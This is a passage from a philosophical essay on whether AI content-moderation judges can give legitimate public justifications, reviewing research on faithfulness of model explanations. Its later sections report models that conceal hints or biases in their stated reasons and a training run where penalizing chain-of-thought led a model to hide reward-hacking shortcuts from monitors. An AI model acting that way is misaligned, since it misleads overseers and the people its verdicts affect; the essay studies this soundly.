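Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues for the first four steps and calls the third the publicity requirement. He imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish she did not drop. The appointment was real, but the constable cannot prove it, and his order seems to give her no reason to obey. If the town wanted to give the constables authority, it failed because it appointed them in secret.

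Binns considers a bank that refuses a loan and defends its scoring system by pointing to the method's past success, which the customer doubts. If the bank's standards always win, its duty to account for the decision becomes a formality, but if the customer's always win, anyone with unusual standards can block even the best system. Appealing to common principles can avoid both problems, though it also limits what the customer can complain about. For example, a tenant who used to get housing because landlords favoured his religion has no reason that others could accept for objecting when a new system stops favouring him.

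The two philosophers do not fully agree. Lazar denies that publicity is a requirement of public justification, since people need to know how a decision came about even, and perhaps especially, when it was unjustified. He also thinks that having the values behind a system on public record, where people can object to them, probably matters more than whether anyone could reasonably reject them. So one can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth.

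**Whether a platform has the relevant kind of power.** Two objections are that removing a post is a small matter compared with prison, and that the person who posted it can leave the platform. Lazar replies in his lecture that although most removals matter little individually, moderation as a whole shapes public debate. States also rely on platforms to enforce laws on copyright and hate speech, and a company that does this acts on the public's behalf. Lazar also thinks that users often lack a reasonable alternative to a platform, which weakens their consent to its terms of service too. He accepts that companies which merely compete in a market face weaker demands, and Binns would hold governments to stricter standards than firms. The argument is therefore stronger for an AI judge that enforces hate speech law than for one that enforces the house rules of a hobby forum.

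**Are good results enough?** Most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that this is sensible in medicine because trials can measure whether the treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. None of these conditions clearly holds for the slaughter post. No trial can establish whether it demeans believers, and the platform has its own interests because it earns money from attention.

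He adds that good decisions made by good procedures can still lack authority. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but its authority comes from a unilateral decision by the company.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, responds to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argued that public reason requires explainable AI wherever a decision affects people's vital interests. Maclure granted that individual humans are often opaque, but he thought that courts, reviews and similar institutions make up for this by supplying reasons, and that nothing comparable exists for opaque AI.

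Da Silva replies that in medicine it does exist. A new tool must pass clinical trials and then a review of safety and efficacy, after which professional guidelines and liability rules govern its use. Doctors have long prescribed lithium without knowing precisely how it helps, yet they could still give patients good reasons to take it. He concludes that public reason demands reasons for permitting a tool, but not strong explainability where institutional review is strong. His conclusion covers at least lower-risk tools that have passed rigorous testing. Where existing review is too lax, he would reform it for all medical products rather than ban opaque AI.

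This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the author must be able to inspect the model's workings. It is less effective against Lazar, who mostly asks for explanations of the whole decision system, such as which rules it applies and whether it treats like cases alike. It also applies poorly to verdicts about value. A regulator can check a tool that recommends treatments for depression against what later happens to the patients, but reviewers can check an AI judge only against disputed readings of "demean". Evidence that lithium works can substitute for an account of how it works, whereas approval of the AI judge does not supply a reason why this post demeans anyone.

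Stone and Mittelstadt think Binns overextends public reason, a theory made for the state. Rawls limited it to fundamental questions partly because citizens share enough values to answer them. Designing an automated system raises detailed questions that those shared values don't settle, such as how much error of each kind to tolerate. Stone and Mittelstadt make exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for groups, such as some professions, whose members already agree on a lot. Elsewhere they prefer democratic authorization, which gives everyone equal influence over a decision even when no argument would satisfy them all.

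They are probably right that shared reasons will not decide the slaughter case. But a test that leaves two outcomes open can still exclude bad grounds for either, as it excluded the appeals to God and to the moral standing of animals. Binns also expects operators who must state acceptable goals and limits in advance to notice problems that legislators could not foresee. Public reason could then narrow the options and a vote could choose among them, but the platform's users have no such vote.

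This incompleteness also limits what a more accurate AI judge could contribute. If reasonable people may rank free criticism above believers' standing or below it, they share no standard that makes one verdict more accurate than another when the verdict depends on that ranking. A more accurate judge would help with facts and with posts that clearly fall on one side, but its accuracy would not give the author of a post a reason why the platform's ranking should prevail over hers.

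### Doubts about public reason itself

Some philosophers, including David Enoch, reject the whole approach. Enoch argues that it misdescribes what people do when they act on their convictions. The author opposes the rite because cruelty is wrong, not because she happens to believe it is. From her point of view, asking her to set that conviction aside is asking her to ignore an important truth. Enoch also distrusts the idealization in the test. If she rejects the platform's reason, it may not comfort her to hear that a more reasonable version of herself would accept it, and it is unclear how this respects the person she actually is. Defenders reply that without some idealization any fanatic could block any rule. This seems right, but it means the test protects actual people less than its wording suggests.

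Steven Wall asked whether the principle of public reason meets its own standard. The principle holds that power must be justified by reasons that all reasonable people can accept. Many reasonable people, including Wall and Enoch, do not accept the principle, so it seems to fail that standard. A defender can reply that the principle is a standard for judging power, not an exercise of power, though it does affect which laws people may support. Or she can count as reasonable only those who accept the principle, but then fewer people are owed a justification.

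If Enoch or Wall is right, a more accurate AI judge's verdict would not be illegitimate merely because it relied on a moral truth that many reasonable people reject. But neither argument shows that the AI has a right to decide. Showing that requires a theory with a different basis for authority.

Joseph Raz's account of authority is the most influential. He held that one party normally has authority over a person if she would better comply with the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by following her own judgement. The author has reasons to avoid showing contempt for believers and reasons to speak up about suffering. If she would balance them better by deferring to the AI judge, it has some authority over her. A more accurate judge would therefore have more authority, though it might have a lot over a careless user and none over a scholar who has studied the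 rite for thirty years. Raz also allowed that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and a campaigner might say this about her own political speech.

Critics doubt that this account captures political authority. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that it does not identify the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Automation raises another difficulty. Raz's account is about when people should follow directives, but the AI judge can remove the post without anyone following a directive. Lazar imagines a virtual city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody can disobey, so a duty to obey has no role, but residents can still ask what gave the designers the right to choose what is possible.

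Richard Arneson holds that the legitimacy of any way of deciding, including democracy, depends on its results, because nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. This theory is the most favourable to a more accurate AI judge, since it gives the platform no principled reason to keep human moderators who do worse. But results include more than the share of correct labels. An AI judge might repeat one mistake across millions of posts, or cause so much resentment that believers and campaigners both leave the platform.

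Lazar disagrees with views like Arneson's and says that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. In an example that Binns quotes, David Estlund says that even if the Pope had a direct line to God's will, it would not follow that others may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. An AI judge that was always right about morality, but for reasons that others could not recognize as good ones, would be in the same position as the Pope. Anyone who finds Estlund's conclusion about the Pope obvious should hesitate to give such an AI authority.

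Arneson could reply that people find the verdict obvious because they do not really believe in the direct line. This reply has some merit, and it points to a practical problem for his own view. People could confirm that an AI judge had better moral judgement than they do only by relying on their own, supposedly worse, judgement. They could check its consistency, look for errors in its reasoning, and see whether that reasoning changes their minds on reflection. But they would then be asking for reasons they can accept, as evidence of accuracy if not as a condition of legitimacy.

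### Whether it matters who gives the reason

As the test has been applied so far, whether a justification passes depends on its content, not on whether a human wrote it. If a moderator's paragraph about believers' equal standing passes, the same paragraph passes when a language model writes it.

A model may even meet the test more easily than a person. The platform can instruct it to avoid appeals to scripture or to disputed views about animals, while a devout moderator may not notice that she is making one. AI could also apply the test to people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that a society could settle on principles by public deliberation and then have a model check human judges' reasoning against them, which would leave judges less room to present their own policy preferences as law.

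However, models are good at writing things that merely sound acceptable. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that they may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree, or settle on safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield. "We value free expression and respect for every community" will offend nobody, but it does not justify removing the slaughter post. A reviewer who applied the test carefully would reject it as insufficient, but one with four hundred notices to get through might accept it.

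Some philosophers also require speakers to believe the reasons they give. Rawls required those who exercise power to "sincerely believe" that their reasons are sufficient, and Micah Schwartzman has developed the idea for citizens and judges. Roughly, he holds that they should offer only public reasons that they believe justify the decision, although they need not disclose all their thinking. He argues for this partly because public argument works badly without sincerity. If a moderator cites believers' equal standing but actually removed the post because she dislikes campaigners, the post's author can completely refute the stated reason without changing her decision.

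Another common objection to convergence is that it is insincere. A platform that sends the believer an argument from scripture and the campaigner an argument from animal welfare seems to offer each of them an argument it does not believe. Paul Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, defends such justifications against this objection. A speaker who openly says "you have this reason, though I do not share it" is hardly lying. But a language model can easily write a different justification for every recipient, fitted to what that person will probably accept. If nobody discloses this, the author cannot know whether she has received the reason for the removal or only the one most likely to make her stop complaining.

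If sincerity requires conscious conviction, an AI judge cannot be shown to be sincere, because nobody knows how to establish that a language model has any. It is unclear how much the author loses by this, since she cannot inspect a human moderator's convictions either. When critics object that human decisions are opaque too, Lazar answers that institutions can explain what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike, without analysing anyone's private motives.

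Schwartzman's worry about wasted argument suggests a less demanding reading, on which a decider is sincere if its decision depends on the reason it gives. An AI judge that cites believers' equal standing to remove a post would then have to treat other attacks on believers' standing the same way, and restore the post if its author showed that it attacked nobody's standing. People can test whether a decider does both, and an AI judge could pass tests that a prejudiced moderator might fail.

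A third possibility is to require sincerity from the people who run the system. This fits Rawls's wording, which concerns the reasons that those who exercise power would give if they had to state them. The platform's head of policy could sincerely believe that the rule is fair and that the model generally applies it well, without having read the slaughter post. A minister whose department decides thousands of cases a week is in much the same position. But if the company adopted the rule to please advertisers, its talk of equal standing is insincere, however well the model works.

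Forst would probably still object that the author had no part in making the rule, but he could say the same if human moderators enforced it. The head of policy can vouch for the rule, but when the author asks why her own post came down, he cannot sincerely give the model's paragraph as the reason unless he has some grounds for thinking that it is.

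## Do the stated reasons match what produced the verdict?

The head of policy would have such grounds if the paragraph were a faithful explanation, meaning one that names the factors that produced the verdict. Suppose the paragraph says that the post demeans believers because it calls one of their sacred rites cruel. If the AI judge would have kept the same sentence about another religion's rite, the paragraph omits a factor that affected the verdict, even if its argument is good. Even a faithful explanation may give the post's author no reason to accept the removal.

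No decider can name everything that contributed to a verdict. The post's author only needs to know whether the stated reasons leave out a factor she could object to, and whether the factors they do name made any difference.

### Changing one thing at a time

Reading the paragraph more closely will not tell her. A tester has to change one factor, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict moves and whether the reasons mention that factor. Say the platform collects 200 posts that call a religious practice cruel and makes two copies of each, which differ only in the religion they name. The AI judge labels all 400 copies, with these invented results:

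| | Second copy removed | Second copy kept |
|---|---|---|
| First copy removed | 85 pairs | 35 pairs |
| First copy kept | 5 pairs | 75 pairs |

The judge removed 120 of the first copies and 90 of the second, a difference of 15 percentage points. In 40 pairs it removed only one copy, the first in 35 pairs and the second in 5. Some of these splits may be noise, since a model can label two nearly identical texts differently for no good reason, but noise alone should produce about as many splits in each direction. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, gives (35 − 5)² / (35 + 5) = 22.5. If the religion made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than one time in twenty.

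The platform then reads the reasons for the 40 split pairs. If the judge treated the choice of religion as relevant in only 4 of them, its explanations usually left out a factor that was changing its verdicts. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) define an "unverbalized bias" in nearly this way, as a factor that significantly shifts decisions but that the model cites in no more than 30 percent of the split pairs. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it in a summary of the case does not. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

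A tester can also change a factor that the reasons do cite. If the word "cruel" was the decisive reason given for removing a post, replacing it with "old-fashioned" should probably keep the post up. In *JPO* (2026), a paper on training models to predict criminal judgments, legal experts edited one fact in each of 500 cases, such as the amount of a drug or the severity of an injury, so that the outcome should reverse. The researchers then counted how often the model's prediction changed accordingly.

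### How well people report their own reasons

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on people for decades. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons. Nearly all denied that position could have influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their choices, so they infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about why people make such choices.

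Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that position may have affected the choices only indirectly. Shoppers who looked from left to right and found no difference may have settled on the last pair they examined, in which case position was never among their reasons. This is a fair point about the cause, but the shoppers' answers were still wrong, because no pair was better made than the others.

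Choosing stockings is also very different from judging a moral question. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg studied moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with twelve statements, either about general moral principles or about current controversies. One statement was that governments ought to forbid the use of mass email surveillance to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a hidden strip of glue pulled away part of the sheet and exposed new wording, so that two of their ratings now appeared beside statements with the opposite meaning. The researchers then asked them to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

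Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one statement. The study shows that a sincere and coherent argument for a moral verdict is poor evidence that the argument produced the verdict, because these people had never reached the verdicts they defended. It doesn't show that people's reasons for their original answers would have been false. Some participants may also have held weak opinions or been reluctant to contradict the researcher, and their survey answers had no consequences.

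Trained judges might do better, since giving reasons is their job. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, adapted from a real one before an international tribunal. The researchers randomly varied whether a weak precedent favoured or disfavoured the defendant, and whether the defendant was fairly sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal relevance.

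The defendant's character changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet in their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

With so few judges, the true effect could be well below or above 45 points. Each judge also saw only one version, so we can't tell which of them would have decided differently about the other man. As a group, though, they left out a factor that affected their decisions, the defendant's character, and cited one that apparently did not. The Québec court in *ARIHQ* valued written reasons because writing them makes a judge test a first impression. These judges also wrote reasons, but the defendant's character still influenced their decisions.

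### The same appeal before a language model

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model behave more like the human judges, with little success.

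A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on which state's law should govern a car accident, a problem that 61 federal judges had already worked on. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in about half of the cases.

So if GPT-4o cites a precedent in its reasons, it is at least citing something that affects its decisions. But Posner and Saran studied decisions, not the accuracy of explanations, and they tested only a few factors, chosen because they might sway humans. A model that ignores a defendant's character may still respond to something no human judge would notice. The results also don't show that the model judged better, because a judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic party may sometimes be doing justice. In both cases there was law to apply, whereas the rule against demeaning posts leaves the AI judge much more to decide.

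### Factors that models leave out

The best-known early work on models is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude some solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on a new question even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning to support it. Only one of 426 such explanations mentioned the pattern.

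Those models are long obsolete. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, but that did not remove the problem. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint said so. According to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25 percent of the time.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. Each model picked the better of two answers to a factual question, or of two pieces of creative writing, and gave a short reason. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, for instance that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual answers, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o picked the first text by 30 percentage points. On creative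 writing, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in its reasons for these choices.

A label can be a good reason for a verdict. A recent answer to a scientific question may well be more reliable than one from 1950, though a judge that relies on the date should say so. It is harder to see why a story should be better for being new. Yet the labels moved verdicts on creative writing more than verdicts on factual answers, by about 23 points on average against 18, and the models mentioned them less often, in about 2 percent of their reasons against 10 percent. This is worrying for verdicts on value, which also lack a clear standard that would limit irrelevant influences. However, the study used only 100 pairs of each kind, and newer models may do better.

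The same experiment also produced the opposite mistake. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons on factual answers, but swapping the ethnicities hardly affected its choices. Someone who read only the reasons would have suspected it of a racial bias it did not show.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for hidden factors in seven models' decisions on job applicants, loans and university admissions. They used other models to suggest factors to test, so that the search was not limited to what the researchers had thought of. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions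 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

Nearly all applicants would have received the same decision either way. The effect is also far smaller than the one Spamann and Klöhn found among judges, although the two tasks are too different to compare properly. Even a small effect can change many outcomes when one model decides every case. If a platform used one model to judge a million posts about religion, a shift of 3.7 percentage points would change the outcome for about 37,000 of them.

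The loan example also exposes a weakness in another definition of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as faithful if the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning rather than bypassing it. That excludes reasoning that has no effect on the answer. But Claude Sonnet 4's decision may well have followed from its reasoning about debts, while the applicant's religion influenced how harshly it reasoned. In that case, someone who checked only whether the answer depended on the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

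*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers are useful, even if incomplete. In its test, a predictor reads a model's explanation of one answer and guesses what the model will answer when some details change. The explanations improved the guesses, so they contain real information about how the model decides. But they can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, then reversed its prediction when the researchers changed the person's race and marital status but not the occupation.

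Researchers don't agree on how to score the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) graded the same kind of evidence with two automatic methods. One rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning as faithful and the other 82.6 percent, with most of the gap coming from hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency. So a single percentage for models' faithfulness doesn't mean much. A result about one factor in one task, like the one about religion and loans, is easier to interpret and closer to what the post's author wants to know.

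### Private reasoning and public justification

Many current models write private reasoning first and then an answer for the user. The person who wrote the slaughter post would normally see only the answer, which can differ a lot from the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its private reasoning and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese model, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 percent. An answer is shorter than the reasoning and has to leave something out, but it is odd to leave out a hint that may have settled the question.

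Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, made a similar comparison for moral verdicts. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection, all without a clearly right option. For each verdict, they separated the reasoning that came before it from the justification the model gave the reader.

They then questioned the model under test about both texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first classified each text by its main type of argument, using a list from argumentation theory that includes arguments from consequences, from analogy and from an established rule. Each type has standard critical questions. For an argument from consequences, for example, one question is how likely those consequences are. The model answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded whether the claims in its defence were reasonable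 to believe, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.

This produced about 3,400 defences, each graded by both models, for 6,778 gradings in all. The two graders agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 percent of cases, and people settled the rest. About 18 percent of the gradings recorded a failure on at least one criterion, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two thirds of the failures. When a model failed, it had usually hedged under questioning until too little was left to support the verdict. The models seldom contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish an evasive qualification from a sensible one, so a model that conceded a good point could lose marks for it.

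The reasoning and the justification used the same type of argument in 58 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 percent of the private reasoning but 16 percent of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text. An AI judge that switched to consequences in this way might decide that the slaughter post shows contempt for something sacred, then tell the post's author that such posts lead to harassment. The author could then show that nobody was harassed without addressing the argument that led to the verdict.

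The models also defended their private reasoning better than their public justifications. People usually expect the opposite, since the public version is the polished one. The gap was consistent across models but small, at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for any criterion. It may be partly due to the set-up, because the models could see both texts when defending their private reasoning but only the justification when defending the justification.

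Another reason for caution is that a single model classified the arguments, so some of the apparent switches may be classification errors. Both graders were also among the nine models they graded. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because it returned its reasoning only in encrypted form. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers had only summaries supplied by the companies, which may not match the actual reasoning. Outsiders checking an AI judge built on one of these models would have the same limited access to its reasoning.

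More fundamentally, the researchers never altered a detail of a dilemma to see whether the verdict changed. Their results therefore show whether a model's reasoning and justification agree and how well the model can defend them, but not whether either identifies what produced the verdict. Both could appeal to compassion when something else was the cause. They could also differ because the model weighed two considerations and reported one in each place.

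In a companion paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tasks, such as monitoring a chemical plant with a developing leak. They reworded each scenario in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. In the most extreme case, the rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. Because the moral facts were the same in every version, no moral reason the model gave there could fully explain its choice. A model can therefore be good at defending whichever verdict it reaches without reliably reaching the same one.

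### What happens when developers penalize the reasoning

If an AI judge's private reasoning showed that it treated religions differently, the platform might penalize such reasoning during training. Google has described the effect of a similar penalty in a small training run. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, but it was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its private reasoning.

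The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

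Anyone who monitored this model by reading its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. This was one small run that was not used in any released model, and the tasks did not involve moral questions. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. A penalty for mentioning religion would reward a model that stopped mentioning it, whether or not religion still affected its verdicts.

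Such accidents are not unique to Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning.)

Training can also improve the match between a model's reasons and its verdicts. The *JPO* researchers trained their model on sample reasoning written by a second model, which had seen both the facts of each case and the real court's judgment. In early experiments, the second model started from the judgment and constructed reasons for it. When the researchers made it reason forward from the facts instead, the model they were training predicted the courts' sentences better, and its predictions responded more reliably when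 a decisive fact changed. The way a platform obtains its sample justifications may therefore matter as much as the number it collects.

### Whether AI judges should meet a higher standard

People's stated reasons are often unfaithful too, so it may seem unfair to demand faithfulness from machines. John Zerilli and colleagues made this complaint in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). When people ask a judge to explain a ruling, they want to know what she believed and was trying to achieve, not how her brain produced the decision. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms should have to provide explanations of about the same kind, and that people who insist on seeing an algorithm's inner workings are applying a double standard, based on too flattering a picture of human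 decisions.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022). Roughly, they argue that explanations in terms of beliefs and aims work between people because people are built alike and can assume a lot about one another. An algorithm may reach its decisions very differently and fail where no human would. In those cases, an explanation in human terms can mislead, and people need to know more about how the system works.

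Spamann and Klöhn's experiment supports Zerilli's argument, because the judges' stated reasons would fail a test that critics often apply only to machines. Anyone who rejects an AI judge simply because its explanations are sometimes unfaithful would have to reject these judges too. But Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that familiarity matters. Lawyers already suspect that a judge may go easier on a likeable defendant, and they have rules and habits to deal with it. Few people would think to ask whether an AI judge reached its verdict because of how the question was worded.

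An AI judge is also much easier to test. A human judge who received the war crimes appeal twice, with a different defendant each time, would notice, so Spamann and Klöhn could compare only groups of judges. The platform can run its AI judge on both copies of 200 posts in a few minutes, and the model will not remember the first copy. Even if the AI's explanations are no worse than those of human moderators, the platform may therefore have to test it more often than anyone tests them, because the tests are so quick and one undetected factor can affect every verdict. This is a double standard for how much testing is required, though the standard for passing could be the same for both.

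An AI judge is easy to test, but the tests reveal only the factors that the tester thinks to vary or that another model suggests. The post's author cannot run 400 copies through the judge herself, and the company might not let outsiders run tests at all. If outsiders can't test it, the AI judge loses much of this advantage over a human one.

### If reasons are commitments

The discussion so far treats a reason as a report of how the verdict was reached. If a reason is a commitment about how to decide later cases, how the verdict was reached may seem irrelevant. Justice Opperman took roughly this view when she gave her own reasons for upholding the South African school order. A platform could likewise commit to its published reason without knowing exactly why the model removed the slaughter post.

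This is a respectable position as long as the platform keeps the commitment. But if the model produces the next thousand verdicts as well, whatever drove the first one will drive those too. Suppose the published reason is that nobody may call a sacred practice cruel, but the judge is in fact stricter about one religion than about others. The platform will then break its commitment every time it keeps a similar post about another faith, probably without noticing. If reasons are commitments, it matters more whether the model's verdicts in general follow the published reason, which the two-copy test measures directly, than whether the paragraph correctly describes how the model reached one verdict.

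Some complaints still depend on why the judge made the decision. If the author suspects that the judge removed her post because of her religion, she wants to know whether it did. Neither a promise of equal treatment from now on nor a good argument that someone could have removed the post for a proper reason would tell her. In discrimination law, the real reason often decides the case. An employer who fired someone for her faith cannot escape liability by pointing out that she was often late, if lateness was not why he fired her.

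### Why winning acceptance proves little

The platform might prefer an easier measure of success, such as the share of people who stop objecting once they have read the AI judge's reasons. Tajouri and colleagues describe justification as an exchange that aims at the recipient's reasoned agreement, so a high share would look like evidence that the reasons were good.

It would be weak evidence, because AI systems can now persuade people better than almost anyone. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which takes more than politeness to a researcher. But the side with the better case need not have won, since debaters can argue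 whichever side they are given.

In an earlier study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A platform that trained its AI judge to reduce complaints might unintentionally make the judge's stated reasons more persuasive but less accurate.

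Readers without expertise have little protection against faulty reasoning that looks professional. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models including GPT-4.1 took the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. The best rulings could pass for real judicial documents among non-experts, but the expert examiners put the accuracy of the models' legal reasoning below 40 percent on average. Today's models would surely do much better, though their mistakes would also be harder for a lay reader to spot.

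A platform that wanted to use acceptance as evidence would need a comparison similar to the trick in the Swedish survey. It could have the model write the best justifications it can for removing the slaughter post and for keeping it, then show each to half of a group of readers. If 80 percent of each half accept the decision they see justified, their agreement reflects the model's skill as a writer, and the author who gives up after reading her notice has not learned whether she was wrong.

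## What it takes for a verdict to be open to challenge

The woman who wrote the slaughter post has read her notice and still thinks the platform was wrong. She could ask what to change so that the AI judge lets the post through. This advice is called recourse, and it assumes that the removal was correct. Or she could argue that the post never broke the rule and should be restored unchanged. The verdict must then be contestable, meaning that she can challenge it on grounds that may overturn it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat recourse and contestability as counterparts, because both aim at a different outcome but start from opposite views about whether the current one is correct.

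An appeal is a procedure in which somebody re-examines a verdict and can reverse it. A platform can offer appeals without making its verdicts contestable. If an author can only press a button marked "disagree", and doesn't know why the verdict went against her, she can get a second review but has no basis for arguing her case. A verdict can also be contestable without a formal appeal, for instance if a moderator reads her email and changes his mind.

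A loan applicant who follows the advice to pay off a debt usually becomes a safer borrower, which suits both him and the bank. Replacing "cruel" with "controversial", as advised, might get the post restored, but the author wanted to say that the rite is cruel.

### True reasons and useless advice

Language models often give bad advice on how to reverse a decision, even where the rules are clear. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone bars admission. Google's model Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason for the denial. That reason was correct, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be denied again because of the home.

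To measure how common this is, Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs, which can compute exactly which changes would reverse a denial. Three sets covered American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four controlled access to software systems. Twenty models wrote a total of 141,750 explanations for denials. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, but not what the person was asking for, could reverse the decision. It therefore had to cite at least one fact from every independent ground for the denial. In six of the seven systems, when a denial had several grounds, an explanation that named only one almost never passed.

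Pass rates on denials with several grounds ranged from 23 percent for the worst model to 99 percent for the best. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true ground, 37 percent would still have left the person denied. Reasoning before answering helped a lot, but six of nine runs with reasoning models still passed less than 80 percent of the time when a denial had four or more grounds.

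Three AI judges graded a sample of the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 percent of them one of the top two marks. These marks separated useful explanations from useless ones poorly, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the judges were asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, two of them separated the explanations well, with GPT-6 Luna scoring 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

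All fourteen open models that had room to improve did better when asked to name every rule behind the denial. Asking for the exact change the person should make did not help the three small models that Arunkumar V tested this way. When the program applied their advice as written, it reversed the denial in only 17 to 21 percent of cases. The programs simplify the real regulations, and the cases are combinations of facts rather than real applicants, so these figures don't measure how often agencies mislead people. They do show that checking whether a reason is true isn't enough to establish whether anyone can use it.

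Challenges face the same difficulty. Suppose the platform had two grounds for removing the slaughter post, the word "cruel" and a bloody photograph, but mentioned only the word. The author could win the argument about the word and her post would still stay down because of the photograph. To challenge the removal properly, she needs to know every ground that would have been enough by itself to remove the post.

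Recourse may also be useless to the author under the study's definition, which doesn't count a change to what the person is asking for. Advising a student to apply for a different grant, for example, is not recourse. If the author is asking to call the rite cruel in public, and the judge removes every post that does so, she has no recourse and can only challenge the verdict or give up.

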